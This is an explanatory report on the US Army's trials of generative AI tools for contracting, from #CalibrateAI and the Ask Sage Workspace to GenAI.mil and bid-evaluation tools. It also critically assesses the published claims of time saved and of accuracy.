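Under the federal acquisition rules of 2024, Army contracting officers also had to look for "organisational conflicts of interest", in which a contractor's other business could bias its work or give it an unfair advantage. For example, LMI could have gained an advantage if its staff had been able to see competitors' prices in the tool, or if it had helped write the requirements for a later purchase of AI software or judged how well its own product performed. There is no public evidence that any of this happened, but these questions were relevant from the start because one aim of #CalibrateAI was to inform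 the Army's wider choice of AI tools.

A free trial made sense because it let the Army learn whether acquisition staff would find the tool useful before paying for thousands of licences. The trial was also meant to be short. The spokesperson told Luckenbaugh that it would run through the second quarter of fiscal 2025, which ended in March.

Critics of free offers worry about what happens when the trial ends. Microsoft gave federal agencies free product upgrades and consulting services worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and a former Microsoft salesperson told ProPublica that this got the government "hooked on Azure", the company's cloud service. Legal experts told ProPublica that the deals sidestepped and might have broken laws that generally bar gifts from contractors and require open competition. In September 2025 Microsoft also offered its Copilot assistant free for up to 12 months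 to millions of existing government users, according to Bloomberg Government's *Microsoft to Offer US Over $6b in Savings on Cloud Services* (2025).

LMI's trial was much smaller, and the Army could have left it more easily. A team's policies and templates are ordinary files it can move to another product, although it would have to rebuild the access settings and learn a new tool. Project Athena reduced the risk further because the Army compared several products, studied their costs and prepared document collections for all of them. LMI may have hoped that the free trial would win it the Army-wide business, but that work later went to Ask Sage.

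## What became of the pilot?

#CalibrateAI lasted about a month as a separate project before it joined Project Athena in November 2024. The Army launched a general AI service for all its staff in May 2025, and the Defense Department launched a bigger one, GenAI.mil, that December. No published results from the original pilot have turned up.

Army staff have had access to several generative AI services since 2024:

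| Service | Who ran it | Opened | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| CamoGPT | Army AI Integration Center | 2024 | Research tool, still open in January 2026 |
| NIPRGPT | Air Force Research Laboratory | June 2024 | Blocked by the Army in April 2025, closed on 31 December 2025 |
| #CalibrateAI | ASA(ALT), with LMI's LIGER | October 2024 | Part of Project Athena from November 2024 |
| Army Enterprise LLM Workspace | Army chief information officer, with Ask Sage | May 2025 | Open in January 2026 |
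| GenAI.mil | Defense Department | December 2025 | The Army's main platform |

### Project Athena

Athena was older and broader than #CalibrateAI. AFCEA's *U.S. Army Gives Update on Generative Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models* reports that Garciga, the Army's chief information officer, was already sharing observations from Athena in August 2024. Chatbots had been useful when they had a narrow focus and well-chosen files, and AI assistants had drafted replies for staff to review. These observations predate the acquisition pilot's launch by two months, so they are not its results.

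Garciga's office and the Army's Office of Enterprise Management compared commercial tools on their features, uses, costs and "deployment architectures", meaning where the software would run and the data would be stored. Some products could run in computing environments the Army already had, while others were specialised models that worked inside an existing system, according to DefenseScoop's *Army evaluating generative AI tools to support business ops* (2025). Individual Army organisations were going to pay for the tools they chose, and the deployment architecture affects the total cost because an office that can afford a tool's licence might not be able to afford the extra cloud computing and storage it needs.

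Athena was due to end in April 2025 with guidance for those organisations. Swanson said the Army would list each tool's strengths and weaknesses rather than "pick one single tool", according to AFCEA's *U.S. Army To Release Research Data from Major Study*. Garciga called it a "fallacy" that a big acquisition would follow. He worried about costs because one organisation had already spent half its budget in eight hours.

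The Army made a service-wide purchase in May. This doesn't strictly contradict what Swanson and Garciga had said, because the contract set a maximum and did not require any office to buy. But an existing contract with one supplier makes that supplier the easiest choice. The promised comparison would have helped offices decide whether it was also the best one, but no public version has turned up.

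### The Army Enterprise LLM Workspace

The U.S. Army announced the Workspace on 15 May 2025. According to ExecutiveBiz's *GenAI at the Army* (2025), it debuted in April and grew out of both Athena and #CalibrateAI. The supplier was Ask Sage, founded by Nicolas Chaillan, a former chief software officer of the Air Force. Its contract let the Army place orders worth up to $49 million over five years, an average of at most $9.8 million a year.

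Users could reach models from OpenAI, Google, Mistral and others through one interface. They signed in with a common access card, the military's electronic ID, and could use the service free for 30 days. After that, they had to ask their organisation for tokens, the units Ask Sage used to measure usage. Garciga's office had bought a limited number, and organisations could buy more under the contract.

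Metering could affect how carefully staff use such a tool. The officer's 40 company replies on generator maintenance total about 80,000 words, or roughly 100,000 tokens. A search that passes only the 20 best-matching passages to the model uses about 10,000 tokens. If the price depends on the amount of text, having the model read every reply costs about ten times as much per question. The search is cheaper but could miss Company 31's warning about repair manuals.

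The Army used the Workspace to write the launch announcement, as a demonstration. The announcement's list of models includes "LLM3A.3.3", apparently a garbled reference to Meta's Llama 3.3. It isn't clear whether the software or a person made the mistake, but nobody corrected it before publication.

About 19,000 people joined in less than 45 days, Garciga said in June 2025. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon AI office, Army award Ask Sage $10M for GenAI expansion* cautions that the free trial may explain some of this growth. Anyone who had joined in the previous 30 days was still using the service for free, so the number of people curious enough to join is weak evidence of how many organisations would pay.

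In June the Defense Department's AI office, CDAO, gave Ask Sage a one-year, $10 million contract to extend the service to the Joint Staff, the Office of the Secretary of Defense and the 11 combatant commands, which direct US forces around the world.

The Workspace also prompted the Army to organise some of its contracting data. Several commands had been asking for access to the same contract information, so the Army invited ACC, which owned the data, to prepare one set for them all, according to AFCEA's *Army's New AI/LLM Tools Boost Productivity* (2025).

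By then Garciga was trying to limit what people used AI for. "Our big lesson learned is, this is expensive stuff to do," he said in DefenseScoop's *Army CIO reining in AI use cases to prevent excess costs*. Staff were paying for AI to answer questions they could have settled with one spreadsheet sum. A review of the Army's job descriptions had used several of a cloud provider's graphics processors, the chips that run AI models, for eight hours. Garciga still wanted to use AI to fill gaps in the acquisition workforce, which had shrunk in the months before.

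### Why the Army blocked NIPRGPT

Garciga had cut off Army access to NIPRGPT over its handling of personal and contract data. The block probably began in April 2025. Garciga dated the decision to that month, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Shutting Down AI Chatbot NIPRGPT* says the block itself began then. Breaking Defense places it later, after the Workspace opened in May.

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Brings ChatGPT into Its Official AI Tool Set* reports that Gabriele Chiulli, chief technology officer of the Army's cloud agency, said the block was part of a move from experiments to everyday use, for which the Army wanted firmer rules. People running an experiment can tolerate some uncertainty about where data goes, but a contracting office that keeps companies' prices in a tool needs to know who can see them and how long the records last.

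According to the Department of the Air Force's *NIPRGPT Cybersecurity FAQ* (2025), its chatbot had an authority to operate. But reciprocity did not require Garciga to accept that approval.

Garciga also thought the government should stop building what it could buy. "Everybody was doing a science project," he said of the government's own chatbots. Software companies had already spent heavily on security and record-keeping, because banks and hospitals also have to control who sees their data. He made an exception for military functions such as targeting, which have no ordinary commercial market.

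Home-built and commercial tools were less distinct than this suggests. NIPRGPT was itself a set of commercial tools that industry had put together with the Air Force's laboratory, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force sunsetting NIPRGPT generative AI platform by Dec. 31*. The practical difference was who maintained the software around the models and answered for its security. Buying the software also created work for the Army. Suppliers such as Palantir, SAP and Salesforce were adding AI to products the Army already used, and Garciga's staff had to renegotiate terms with them to keep Army data safe. Garciga told Breaking Defense he was sure they would "miss some things."

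The Army kept its own chatbot, CamoGPT, but moved it back to research once the Workspace was available.

### The missing results

The Army's public statements about #CalibrateAI do not include the number of participants, the tasks they tried, how often the tool was wrong or how much staff time the trial took. The Army may have an internal evaluation. Swanson had left for the consulting firm Cypress International by June 2025, which may be one reason no report appeared under the pilot's name.

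In January 2025 Swanson said that generative AI had shown promise in assessing documents related to requests for information and in searching the department's policies, according to DefenseScoop. Summarising replies to such requests was the one task the Army had described for #CalibrateAI, so Swanson's comment may be based on the pilot.

ExecutiveBiz reported that in the Army's 2024 tests, the tools also did well at analyzing "vendor proposals" for acquisition staff but gave muddled answers about safety data for the helicopter fleet. These results are second-hand and include no numbers, and ExecutiveBiz does not specify which product produced them. "Vendor proposals" could mean early replies to a request for information or actual bids, which need stricter handling.

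The Army next bought a similar service and opened it to the whole force. It probably wouldn't have done so if the pilots had gone badly, so the purchase is a little more evidence that officials saw value in them. But officials may have been responding to demand from staff or pressure to adopt AI, which could both exist even if the tools gave inaccurate answers.

The Army wanted one service that would give recruiters, lawyers and press officers, as well as contracting staff, access to several models. LIGER had the narrower job of searching document collections, so the choice of Ask Sage does not show that LIGER performed poorly. Price may have mattered too, but the Army did not publish a comparison of the two products' costs.

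The launch announcement for the Workspace emphasised access, security and the range of models. It did not mention citations or warnings about hallucinations, which had been central to the case for #CalibrateAI. Chaillan told Breaking Defense that, to catch errors, Ask Sage has several models check each other's answers and uses conventional software for further checks. This could catch a mistake that only one model makes. But if every model receives the same 20 passages, none of them will receive Company 31's warning. The Army has not said publicly what it learned from the pilot about flagging hallucinations.

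### GenAI.mil

On 9 December 2025 the Defense Department launched GenAI.mil for about three million military staff, civilians and contractors. Its first models came from Google's Gemini for Government. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told practically everyone in the department to use it. By early February 2026 the Army was one of five military branches that had made it their preferred platform, according to DefenseScoop's *5 out of 6 military branches have elevated GenAI.mil*. Users and outside experts worried about leaks and about how little testing and training had preceded the order. The department gave few details in response.

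The launch ended NIPRGPT, which more than 700,000 people had used. The Air Force had planned to close it in 2026 but instead shut it down on 31 December, after giving users three weeks' notice. Users lost their chat histories and workspaces. Their uploaded files did not move to GenAI.mil automatically, and the Air Force provided no export tool. A contracting office that had spent months organising documents in NIPRGPT would have had to save them and organise them again.

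GenAI.mil now does some of the work the Army tried LIGER for. According to CDAO (2026), the department began moving policy search to GenAI.mil in June 2026 from GAMECHANGER, a search tool with more than 50,000 defence policy documents. Acquisition staff can therefore look up policy in a general service. The Army has also returned to specialised contracting tools and was testing several in 2026.

ChatGPT and Grok, from Elon Musk's AI business, joined Gemini on 31 August 2026. The department had also planned to add Anthropic's Claude, but they disagreed about limits on its use. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Anthropic wanted the contract to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and use in connection with lethal autonomous weapons, while the department wanted to use the model for any lawful purpose. The department then designated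 Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" and told staff to remove its products from national security systems. A federal judge ruled in late August that these actions were illegal, but Claude was still absent when the other two models were added. Staff can therefore lose access to a model for reasons unrelated to its performance.

Figures for GenAI.mil's use conflict:

- On 15 June 2026, Constantin (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*, reported 1.5 million daily users. This was probably the total number of people who had ever used it.
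- On 26 June, CDAO put that total at more than 1.6 million.
- In September, James Mazol, a senior defence research official, put the total at 1.7 million and said that about 500,000 people used generative AI nearly every day, according to Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*.
- A day after Harper's article, Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, reported a weekly figure higher than Mazol's total. The two officials may have counted different things.

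Mazol's figures are the most useful because they separate regular users from people who have tried the platform. However, his comparison with earlier use exaggerates the growth. He said about 80,000 people in the department used generative AI when the second Trump administration began in January 2025, but NIPRGPT alone had passed that number within three months of its June 2024 launch.

### Is the Workspace still open?

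An Army spokesperson said the Workspace was still running in January 2026 and offered more than 23 models, according to DefenseScoop's *Army's CamoGPT won't be phased out* (2026). In February, Air & Space Forces Magazine described GenAI.mil as the only approved AI platform. The Army's own statement is better evidence of what its staff could use, and DefenseScoop also reported that month that the Army would not completely cut off its older tools.

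GenAI.mil nevertheless made the Workspace harder to sell. Koppelman and Spendley's *Did The Pentagon-OpenAI Deal Kill BigBear?* describes GenAI.mil as a free alternative that did much of the same work. BigBear.ai, a defence contractor, had announced a $250 million deal to buy Ask Sage 29 days before GenAI.mil launched. An affiliate of Koppelman and Spendley's publisher was betting that BigBear.ai's share price would fall, so the publisher had a financial interest in bad news about the company. Their point about price still makes sense, because an Army office that must buy tokens needs a reason not to use the free service.

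One reason could be access to more models. Chaillan complained that GenAI.mil users had to "start from scratch every time they switch models", although he was criticising a competitor. Another could be classified work. Ask Sage said in early 2026 that it had approvals for this work that GenAI.mil lacked, and the Army Intelligence and Security Command was among its new customers that year, according to Quartz. But this advantage may not last, because Mazol said in September that the department would also put its leading commercial models on secret and top secret networks.

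The department's $10 million contract with Ask Sage was for one year, so it would have ended around June 2026 unless officials renewed it. The Army's own contract allows orders until 2030, but the Army might not place any. The January statement is the latest public confirmation found, so the Workspace's status in December 2026 is uncertain.

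## What AI tools is Army contracting testing in 2026?

GenAI.mil and the Workspace are general-purpose services, so a contracting officer using one has to choose the documents, write the request and decide where the answer belongs in the contract file. Since 2024, Army offices have also been developing tools for single steps of a purchase, such as preparing the requirement package or comparing bids with the solicitation. The developer decides in advance which documents each tool needs and what it should produce, so the officer has less to set up.

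Jewell (2026), who heads an innovation branch at ACC's Detroit Arsenal centre, doubts that AI will save thousands of hours across a whole purchase. In *AI in Contracting*, Jewell argues that the Army has to "think smaller" and improve individual tasks. One example is DORA, a bot that helps contracting officers decide whether a company is "responsible", meaning fit to receive a contract. DORA automates an existing process and generates no new text, and the officer still makes the decision.

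Contracting staff have come up with their own tools for specific tasks. ACC held an AI contest in 2025 and then competed against the Air Force, with 225 entries in all. ACC's winning ideas included tools for writing formal determinations, closing out finished contracts and summarising performance requirements, according to the U.S. Army.

The larger projects are at very different stages:

| Tool | Step of the purchase | Developer | Latest known stage |
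|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement-package prototypes | Preparing the package | Three small firms, for PEO Enterprise | Two contract awards in fiscal 2025, wider tests in 2026 |
| Govly | Preparing the package | Govly, with ACC staff at Rock Island | One hardware purchase in 2025 |
| Smart Contracting Initiative | The package and other steps | Several companies, including Zolon Tech | Tests at three centres from January 2026 |
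| Army MAX | From requirement to solicitation | ACC staff | Pilot in August 2026 |
| FAST TRACK | Evaluating bids | ACC staff | In use since 2025 |
| Planned source selection tools | Evaluating bids | Small firms, for PEO Enterprise | No confirmed funding |
| ATLAS | The whole purchase | Army procurement office | Plan presented in April 2026 |
| AI-PUPS and PAMela | Not explained | Army procurement office | Demonstration in April 2026 |

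### The requirement package

The package prototypes grew out of a call for proposals for an AI system that would help programme managers prepare the package, evaluate bids and monitor the contract, according to Sweetspot's summary of the call, *A/I Enabled ARP, Select, and Monitor*. The Army decided to start with the package.

In September 2024 the Army's Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR) programme, which pays small firms to develop technology the government needs, gave three firms two-year contracts worth up to $2 million each. The firms skipped the usual feasibility stage and went straight to prototypes. Each had to deliver a basic tool that guides staff through the package and a sample AI-generated request for proposals that the Army could post on SAM.gov, according to ExecutiveGov's *PEO Enterprise Developing AI Tool for Contracting Documents*.

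Staff give such a tool their draft requirement documents, and when a detail changes in one, the tool helps them update the others. Suppose the brigade with the generators has 20 of them and decides they need service quarterly instead of monthly. Someone changes the performance work statement. Service visits fall from 240 a year to 80, so the cost estimate, the inspection plan and the sheet where bidders enter their prices have to change too.

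If the price sheet still lists 240 visits, one company may price 240 and another 80. If both charge $500 a visit, the first bid is $120,000 and the second is $40,000. A careful bidder will probably ask which number is right. The Army then has to answer, correct the solicitation and perhaps give everyone more time. If nobody asks, the evaluators cannot fairly compare the bids, and the loser has grounds for a protest. The Army generally cannot award a contract while GAO considers a protest, which can take up to 100 days.

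*Army AI prototypes speed up acquisition, enable faster capability delivery* (Christ, 2026) does not explain how the prototypes find the places that need to change. They could store each fact once and fill in every document from that record, as a mail merge does with names and addresses. This works well for numbers and dates that appear in a fixed place. They could also use a language model to read the whole package and look for passages that conflict with the new text. A model could connect "quarterly service" with "240 visits", which a simple search for "monthly" would miss. But it could also make unwanted changes, such as switching the contractor's monthly invoices to quarterly.

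Contracting staff check the final package for accuracy. A list of the tool's edits would help them catch the wrong edit to the invoices, but it would not show passages the tool missed. The documents can also be consistent and still state the wrong requirement. If the generators run in heavy dust and do need monthly service, the tool will repeat the brigade's mistake in every document, and reviewers will see no contradiction.

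A cleaner package would probably do more to prevent questions and corrections than to prevent successful protests. Across the federal government, GAO upheld 14% of the protests it decided on their merits in fiscal 2025. The most common reasons were unreasonable technical evaluations, cost or price evaluations, and rejections of proposals. All three occur after bids come in, although a muddled solicitation can contribute to them. These figures exclude the many protests that end early because the agency agrees to fix the problem.

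PEO Enterprise used one of the prototypes for two contract awards in fiscal 2025, both for supplies. Christ reports that by February 2026 the Army was trying the tools on services and on supplies other than IT. Services are likely to be harder, because a contract like the generator one has to describe a year of acceptable work, while an order for laptops needs quantities, specifications and delivery dates. The SBIR contracts should have ended around September 2026, but no public account of the three firms' final deliverables has turned up.

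The prototypes were also not connected to the Army's contract-writing software in February. Users had to download the finished files and transfer them by hand, so someone could file an old version of a document the tool had just corrected. Colleran, who directs acquisition management at PEO Enterprise, wants the tool to fill in the solicitation and send the package directly to the official contract file.

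ACC's Rock Island centre has tried another product, Govly, for the same job. Its IT contracting team was working with a partner organisation to train the AI system to write requirement packages, according to *Strategic IT team increasing efficiency in their requirements* (Urbaniak, 2026). The team tested it on one purchase of IT hardware at the end of fiscal 2025. That purchase may have been one of PEO Enterprise's two awards, since the timing and type of goods fit, but the Army has not connected them. The team's next target was 15,000 requirements under ITES-4H, an Army-wide arrangement for buying IT hardware. One successful purchase is weak evidence for an expansion of that size, though hardware orders resemble each other more than most purchases do.

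### The Smart Contracting Initiative

ACC began a larger search for tools on 27 August 2025, when its Aberdeen Proving Ground centre published a call for solutions on behalf of the Army's chief of staff and two commands. According to Army Contracting Command (2025), contracting was largely manual, required a lot of drafting and several levels of approval, and routinely took more than a year for high-value contracts. The Army wanted AI to make the process faster and more accurate and to help with compliance.

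Companies had until 26 September to reply, after a two-week extension. The centre evaluated replies in batches as they arrived and made three awards with fiscal 2025 money. It then had to pause during the government shutdown. By 10 December it had finished evaluating the remaining proposals, but it could make more awards only if fiscal 2026 funding became available. Companies that replied early had an advantage because they competed for money that was already available.

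One of the winners was Zolon Tech, a small business in Herndon, Virginia. HigherGov (2025), a database of federal contracts, lists a fixed-price contract for $1.39 million that ran for six months from 30 September 2025 and drew 102 bids. The contract's only stated purpose is to buy "contracting tools" for the initiative, so it's unclear which step of a purchase Zolon's product handles. The names of the other two winners were not found.

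Staff at the Aberdeen, Detroit Arsenal and Rock Island centres began testing prototypes under the initiative in January 2026. One prepares requirement packages. Christ describes it together with the SBIR prototypes, which suggests that the two efforts overlap. The January tests may therefore include products the Army had already paid for in 2024. The Army has said little about what the other prototypes do.

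Zolon's contract ended on 30 March, so if its product was part of the January tests, staff had about three months with it under that contract. That is long enough to find out whether people can use a tool, but too short to follow a high-value purchase from first draft to award, which often takes more than a year. McCreary and Stock described the pilots as under way at the end of June, so they continued into the summer in some form.

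### Army MAX

Army MAX (Army Marketplace, Automation, and eXecution) covers more of the purchase than a package tool does. Angela Kim, a contracting officer, and Ben Graw, a contract specialist, developed it at Rock Island with ACC's information technology staff in Huntsville, Alabama. The platform is for buying services in general, although the headline of Urbaniak's August 2026 article refers to buying "AI services".

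The unit that needs a service enters its requirement through a guided form, which connects to its contracting office. For the generators, someone in the brigade might enter how many there are, where they are and how often they need service. The AI checks the requirement, flags missing documents, helps build the solicitation package and posts it to SAM.gov. If the brigade has forgotten its inspection plan, it could find out while filling in the form instead of weeks later, when a contract specialist opens the file.

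The Army says the AI "validates the requirement", which could mean several things. Software can easily check that every field is filled in and compare the number of visits in two documents. To judge whether the brigade needs 20 generators, it would need information about the mission that is probably not in the form. The contracting officer remains responsible for the solicitation, but the Army has not described what that officer reviews before Army MAX posts it. That review matters more than a check on an early draft because companies start spending money on their bids once the notice is public.

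The platform was still a pilot in August. The Army was testing whether it shortens the time before an award, produces packages that comply with the rules, and is easier for units and contracting officers to use. Graw said the main difficulties during development were a furlough, licensing problems, and cybersecurity approval, none of which had much to do with the quality of the AI. The pilot currently stops at the solicitation, but later versions should connect to the Army's existing contracting systems and let companies submit quotes.

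### Tools for evaluating bids

The Army already uses AI in source selection. FAST TRACK, a tool that ACC staff built, compares a solicitation with the companies' proposals and lists strengths, weaknesses, opportunities and observations for the evaluators to verify or change. Evaluators can ask it to expand on a finding. It then drafts a write-up they can use in their evaluation report, according to Urbaniak (2025) in *S3COE team adopts FAST TRACK tool for better source selection efficiency*.

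Charles Gram and Thomas Phillips of the Detroit Arsenal centre developed FAST TRACK with headquarters IT staff, going from concept to prototype in six weeks. Rock Island's source selection team was an early user. The Army describes the tool as a closed AI system and "not a language learning module", probably meaning "large language model". If so, the Army has not explained what kind of software writes the findings.

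At least one team adopted FAST TRACK in a hurry. Jennifer Barker, who directs IT contracting at Rock Island, said a critical programme was behind schedule, so the team changed its solicitation days before the closing date to allow the tool's use. "We knew little about the new system," Barker said in Urbaniak's February 2026 article, which also reports that the tool got the work back on track. Evaluators can remove a weakness the tool has reported wrongly, but they need to know what errors it tends to make to judge how hard to look for one it has missed. A losing bidder has sued the Army over alleged AI errors in an evaluation for White Sands Missile Range, Defense One (2026) reported.

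PEO Enterprise also wanted small firms to build source selection software, and the SBIR programme opened a topic for it in February 2025, worth up to $2 million over 18 months. The winner would have to deliver a first working version within 30 days, and the software would eventually have to cover everything from the solicitation to the award. According to the U.S. Army's *AI Enabled Source Selection Solution for Contract Proposal Evaluation* (2025), human evaluators varied in experience, grew tired, treated bidders inconsistently and strayed from the published criteria. The Army hoped software could find such inconsistencies in seconds.

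Only winners of xTechIgnite, an Army technology contest that covered many other subjects, could apply. Up to 24 firms could win the contest and then compete for a combined $27 million or less in SBIR funding, according to the U.S. Army's *Army SBIR|STTR and xTech Join Venrock and America’s Frontier Fund*. The source selection topic closed in August 2025.

It is unclear whether the Army ever funded these tools. In February 2026, Colleran still only expected SBIR awards for two of them during fiscal 2026, which ended on 30 September. No public record of either award has turned up, but small research contracts often go unannounced, so the Army may not have dropped the idea. A year after the topic opened, PEO Enterprise was still waiting for its tools, while ACC staff had built and started using FAST TRACK.

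### ATLAS and the new oversight board

The Army plans to connect this kind of work through ATLAS, the Acquisition Total Life cycle Automation System. Officials presented it in April 2026 at a two-day Pentagon meeting chaired by Kimberly Buehler, the Army's deputy assistant secretary for procurement. ATLAS would be a layer of software over the Army Contract Writing System, which staff use to write and manage contracts, and would turn that system into a "fully AI-enabled platform", according to McCreary and Stock. ATLAS was still a concept in April. The Army has set a target for how much time it should save, but officials have not explained which steps the AI would perform or what staff would check.

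Adding a layer to the Army Contract Writing System makes sense because the Army has only just moved its staff to that system. *Transforming Army contracting* (Martino, 2025) reports that it handled 95 contract awards and changes in fiscal 2023, 3,022 in fiscal 2024 and 45,324 in fiscal 2025, when it had 7,273 users and carried $17 billion in spending. Replacing the system again would be expensive and unpopular. A layer could also spare staff the manual transfer of package files that Colleran described.

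But the new AI layer would depend on a system that was not yet stable, although its backlog of critical support incidents fell from 808 in February 2025 to 133 that September. If the system fails to save a change or loses a connection, the AI layer will not fix the problem and may hide it from the user.

At the same meeting, the Army launched the Procurement Capability Advisory Board to oversee tools for the whole life of a purchase. It replaced a board that had dealt only with the Army Contract Writing System. The wider remit is useful because the projects have begun to overlap, and someone has to decide which to keep. Army MAX's developers also want to cover everything from requirement to award, Govly and the SBIR prototypes both prepare packages, and FAST TRACK does much of what PEO Enterprise wanted from small firms.

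The Army's description of the board emphasises fast delivery, users' needs and cooperation across the Defense Department. It does not mention testing the tools for errors or the power to stop one that performs badly. The board may have those duties, but the Army has not made them public.

The procurement office's automation team demonstrated two in-house tools at the meeting, AI-PUPS (AI-Powered Public Square) and PAMela. McCreary and Stock do not explain what either tool does, who uses it or how far along it is. They refer readers to an internal procurement site labelled "PAM", so PAMela may be an assistant for finding material there, but that is a guess from the name. Craig Stiller, who leads the team, said AI should support human judgement, not replace it.

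### Which delays can the tools reach?

In July 2026, Danielle Moyer, a senior ACC official, said that "every contract gets delayed" and that pricing was holding up every programme then waiting for an award, according to GovCIO Media's *Army Seeks Faster Software Buying Through Contracting Changes*.

According to the article, ACC has more than 1,000 contracting professionals and handles about $15 billion a year. These figures must describe Moyer's own centre at Aberdeen Proving Ground, which specialises in software and digital systems. Bennet calls Moyer executive director of the whole command, but the U.S. Army's *Smarter Acquisition* lists Moyer as executive director of the Aberdeen centre. The whole command must also handle more than $15 billion, because its Redstone Arsenal centre alone awarded more than $34.2 billion in 2025, according to the U.S. Army. Moyer's remarks are therefore good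 evidence about software purchases at Aberdeen but weaker evidence about generator maintenance at another centre.

The pricing disputes come from how the government judges the cost of software work. The main federal purchasing rules have no section on software, so price analysts may compare a specialist in SAP, a complex business system, with the government's general IT staff and conclude that the company's rate is too high. Even a perfect requirement package would not settle these disputes, because they are about what the work is worth. Jewell suggests that AI could check thousands of lines in a proposal and offer an "ideal" unit price for each, but none of the tools the Army has described in detail does this. Such a tool could also repeat the analysts' mistake if its price data came from the wrong kind of job.

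The Army can eliminate some paperwork without AI. An AI tool could help someone write a 110th justification for buying Oracle software, but the Army would save more effort by not needing one. Barker's team wrote nearly 10 "class" justifications, each of which covers repeated purchases of the same type of software. The Army also awarded 14 enterprise contracts in eight months so that many offices can buy from one agreement, the U.S. Army reported in March 2026.

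Moyer also complained that many of the Army's digital marketplaces still require a competition for every purchase, so commanders cannot buy software as easily as a private customer can. GovCIO Media connects a "smart contracting tool initiative" at ACC with this problem. Judging by the name, this appears to be the Smart Contracting Initiative, although the August 2025 call was about drafting, approvals and compliance. ACC may have widened its aims since then. Even if software makes a marketplace easier to use, the rules may still require a competition.

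The tools seem most likely to help with workload. Each contracting officer at Moyer's centre manages about 300 actions a year, more than one per working day, though these presumably include many small orders and changes. That leaves little time to learn how a particular software market works. If a tool found missing documents and kept the package consistent, officers could spend more time on prices and negotiations, which might indirectly shorten the pricing disputes. It would help less with approvals, since a quickly drafted file can still wait on a manager's desk.

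For some technology purchases, Moyer wants the Army to test companies' products first, then invite the qualified companies to submit only a price and award the contract to the lowest bidder within 30 days. Companies would write no proposals, so the Army would have much less to read and a tool like FAST TRACK would have almost nothing to compare. The Army would still have to describe what it needs and decide which products pass the test.

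## Do the tools save time, and how often are they wrong?

AI tools probably save Army staff time on drafting and checking documents, but no known public measurement shows how much sooner contracts are awarded as a result. The official figures are mostly goals, estimates and sales claims. There is little independent evidence on accuracy. In the few tests on procurement documents, AI found most of the faults that human reviewers did, but it did worse at drafting rules and at planning a large programme.

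### What the official figures measure

Christ makes the Army's boldest claim, that an AI tool can cut the time to complete a requirement package from weeks to hours, and in some cases to minutes. Christ doesn't say how many packages this is based on, how long they took on average before and after, or who, if anyone, timed the work. PEO Enterprise had used a prototype for two supply contracts, but the Army has not compared those contracts with similar purchases made without it.

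It is also unclear whether the hours include time spent checking. Reviewing a 300-page package at three minutes a page takes 15 hours, so "minutes" can only refer to how long the software takes to produce the text.

The goal of ATLAS, the planned AI layer over the Army's contract-writing system, is to save at least 40% of the time per contract, according to McCreary and Stock. ATLAS was only a concept at the time, so its savings could not yet be measured. The goal could refer to staff hours or to calendar time. A specialist who finishes a form in one hour instead of four saves three hours of work, but the contract comes no sooner if the form then waits two weeks for a signature.

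McCreary and Stock also credit the procurement office's automation team with more than $30 million a year in "cost avoidance", which usually means costs an organisation would otherwise have had, often in staff time, rather than money it can cut from its budget. The Army has not explained the calculation or listed the tools it covers, and some of the savings may come from older bots that generate no text. Assuming an hour of staff time costs $75, $30 million pays for 400,000 hours, or about 50 hours a year for each of the Army's 8,000 contracting staff. That is 2.4% of a working year, which is believable but far below 40%.

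The best-known figure, 50,000 hours saved on job descriptions, is an estimate. The U.S. Army said that its Enterprise LLM Workspace had updated 300,000 descriptions in a week and that a person would need about 10 minutes to review each one, which comes to 50,000 hours. The 10 minutes is an assumption, which Defense One (2025) had already reported in April. The calculation leaves out the time staff spent preparing the job and checking the results. By June, Ask Sage (2025), the Workspace's supplier, was advertising the figure as more than 50,000 hours of manual labour saved.

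Garciga, the Army's chief information officer, gave AFCEA a different account. He said updating 30,000 descriptions would have taken 45 people 30 days, but three people did it with AI in less than two weeks. Assuming eight-hour days and five-day weeks, that is 10,800 hours of manual work against at most 240 hours with AI. The saving would still be very large, but only about a fifth of the advertised one. Garciga may have been describing a different job, or one of the accounts may have the wrong number of zeros.

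Garciga also said that staff now take an average of 35 days to triage a new Army regulation, compared with up to 120 days before. The earlier figure is a maximum, so the average saving could be much less than 85 days. If the old average was 50 days, for example, the average saving would be 15 days.

### AcqBot and the suppliers' claims

The Defense Department's AI office, CDAO, developed AcqBot as a prototype tool for writing contracts, according to DefenseScoop's *AI bot developed to help Defense Department write contracts faster*. It cannot make contracting decisions, according to Potomac Officers Club's *Pentagon Building AI Tool to Speed Up Contract Writing*. Radha Plumb, then head of CDAO, told Luckenbaugh that AcqBot increased the speed of contract writing by about 400%.

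The same number appears in *AcqBot*, a flyer from Tradewinds, the department's marketplace for AI products. The flyer advertises work that is "400% faster" in one place and "4x the manual pace" in another. Work that is 400% faster goes at five times the manual pace, so a 10-hour job would take two hours. At four times the pace, it would take two and a half. The difference is small, but it suggests that the number did not come from a careful test. The flyer also gives no sample, baseline or type of contract. Plumb said that people check the text at every stage, but did not say whether the 400% includes their time.

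Ask Sage's claims are larger. Its founder, Chaillan, told AFCEA that acquisition experts could complete 50 tasks in the time one used to take. He also said that software developers could write code 35 times faster. In a June 2025 press release, the company claimed "up to 35X" for the "operational velocity" of defence teams in general, and savings of 95% on security paperwork. It did not describe a test behind any of these numbers.

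An Army team that plans business software used language models to cut its planning and requirements timelines by more than 80% and halved the number of people in its planning sessions, according to the U.S. Army's *Army business systems team earns top honors from Department of War* (2026). Tasks that had taken weeks took days. The source is an award announcement that does not list the projects compared, and the team was deciding what future software should do, not buying it.

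The most detailed estimate for actual purchasing comes from an Air Force trial. *Augmented Acquisition* (Haroun, 2026) describes software that checks contracting documents for the 39th Contracting Squadron at Incirlik Air Base in Türkiye. Haroun runs Eudia, which makes the software and estimates that it could shorten simple purchases by 31% and competitive source selections by 43%. Both percentages are in square brackets in the published paper, like placeholders in a draft.

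The 43% is a forecast by the seller. The trial had produced about five months of data, and a competitive source selection usually takes 240 days, according to Air Force Test Center lead times in the same paper, so one that began on the trial's first day would not normally have finished. Haroun calls the results preliminary and does not describe a comparison group of purchases made without the software.

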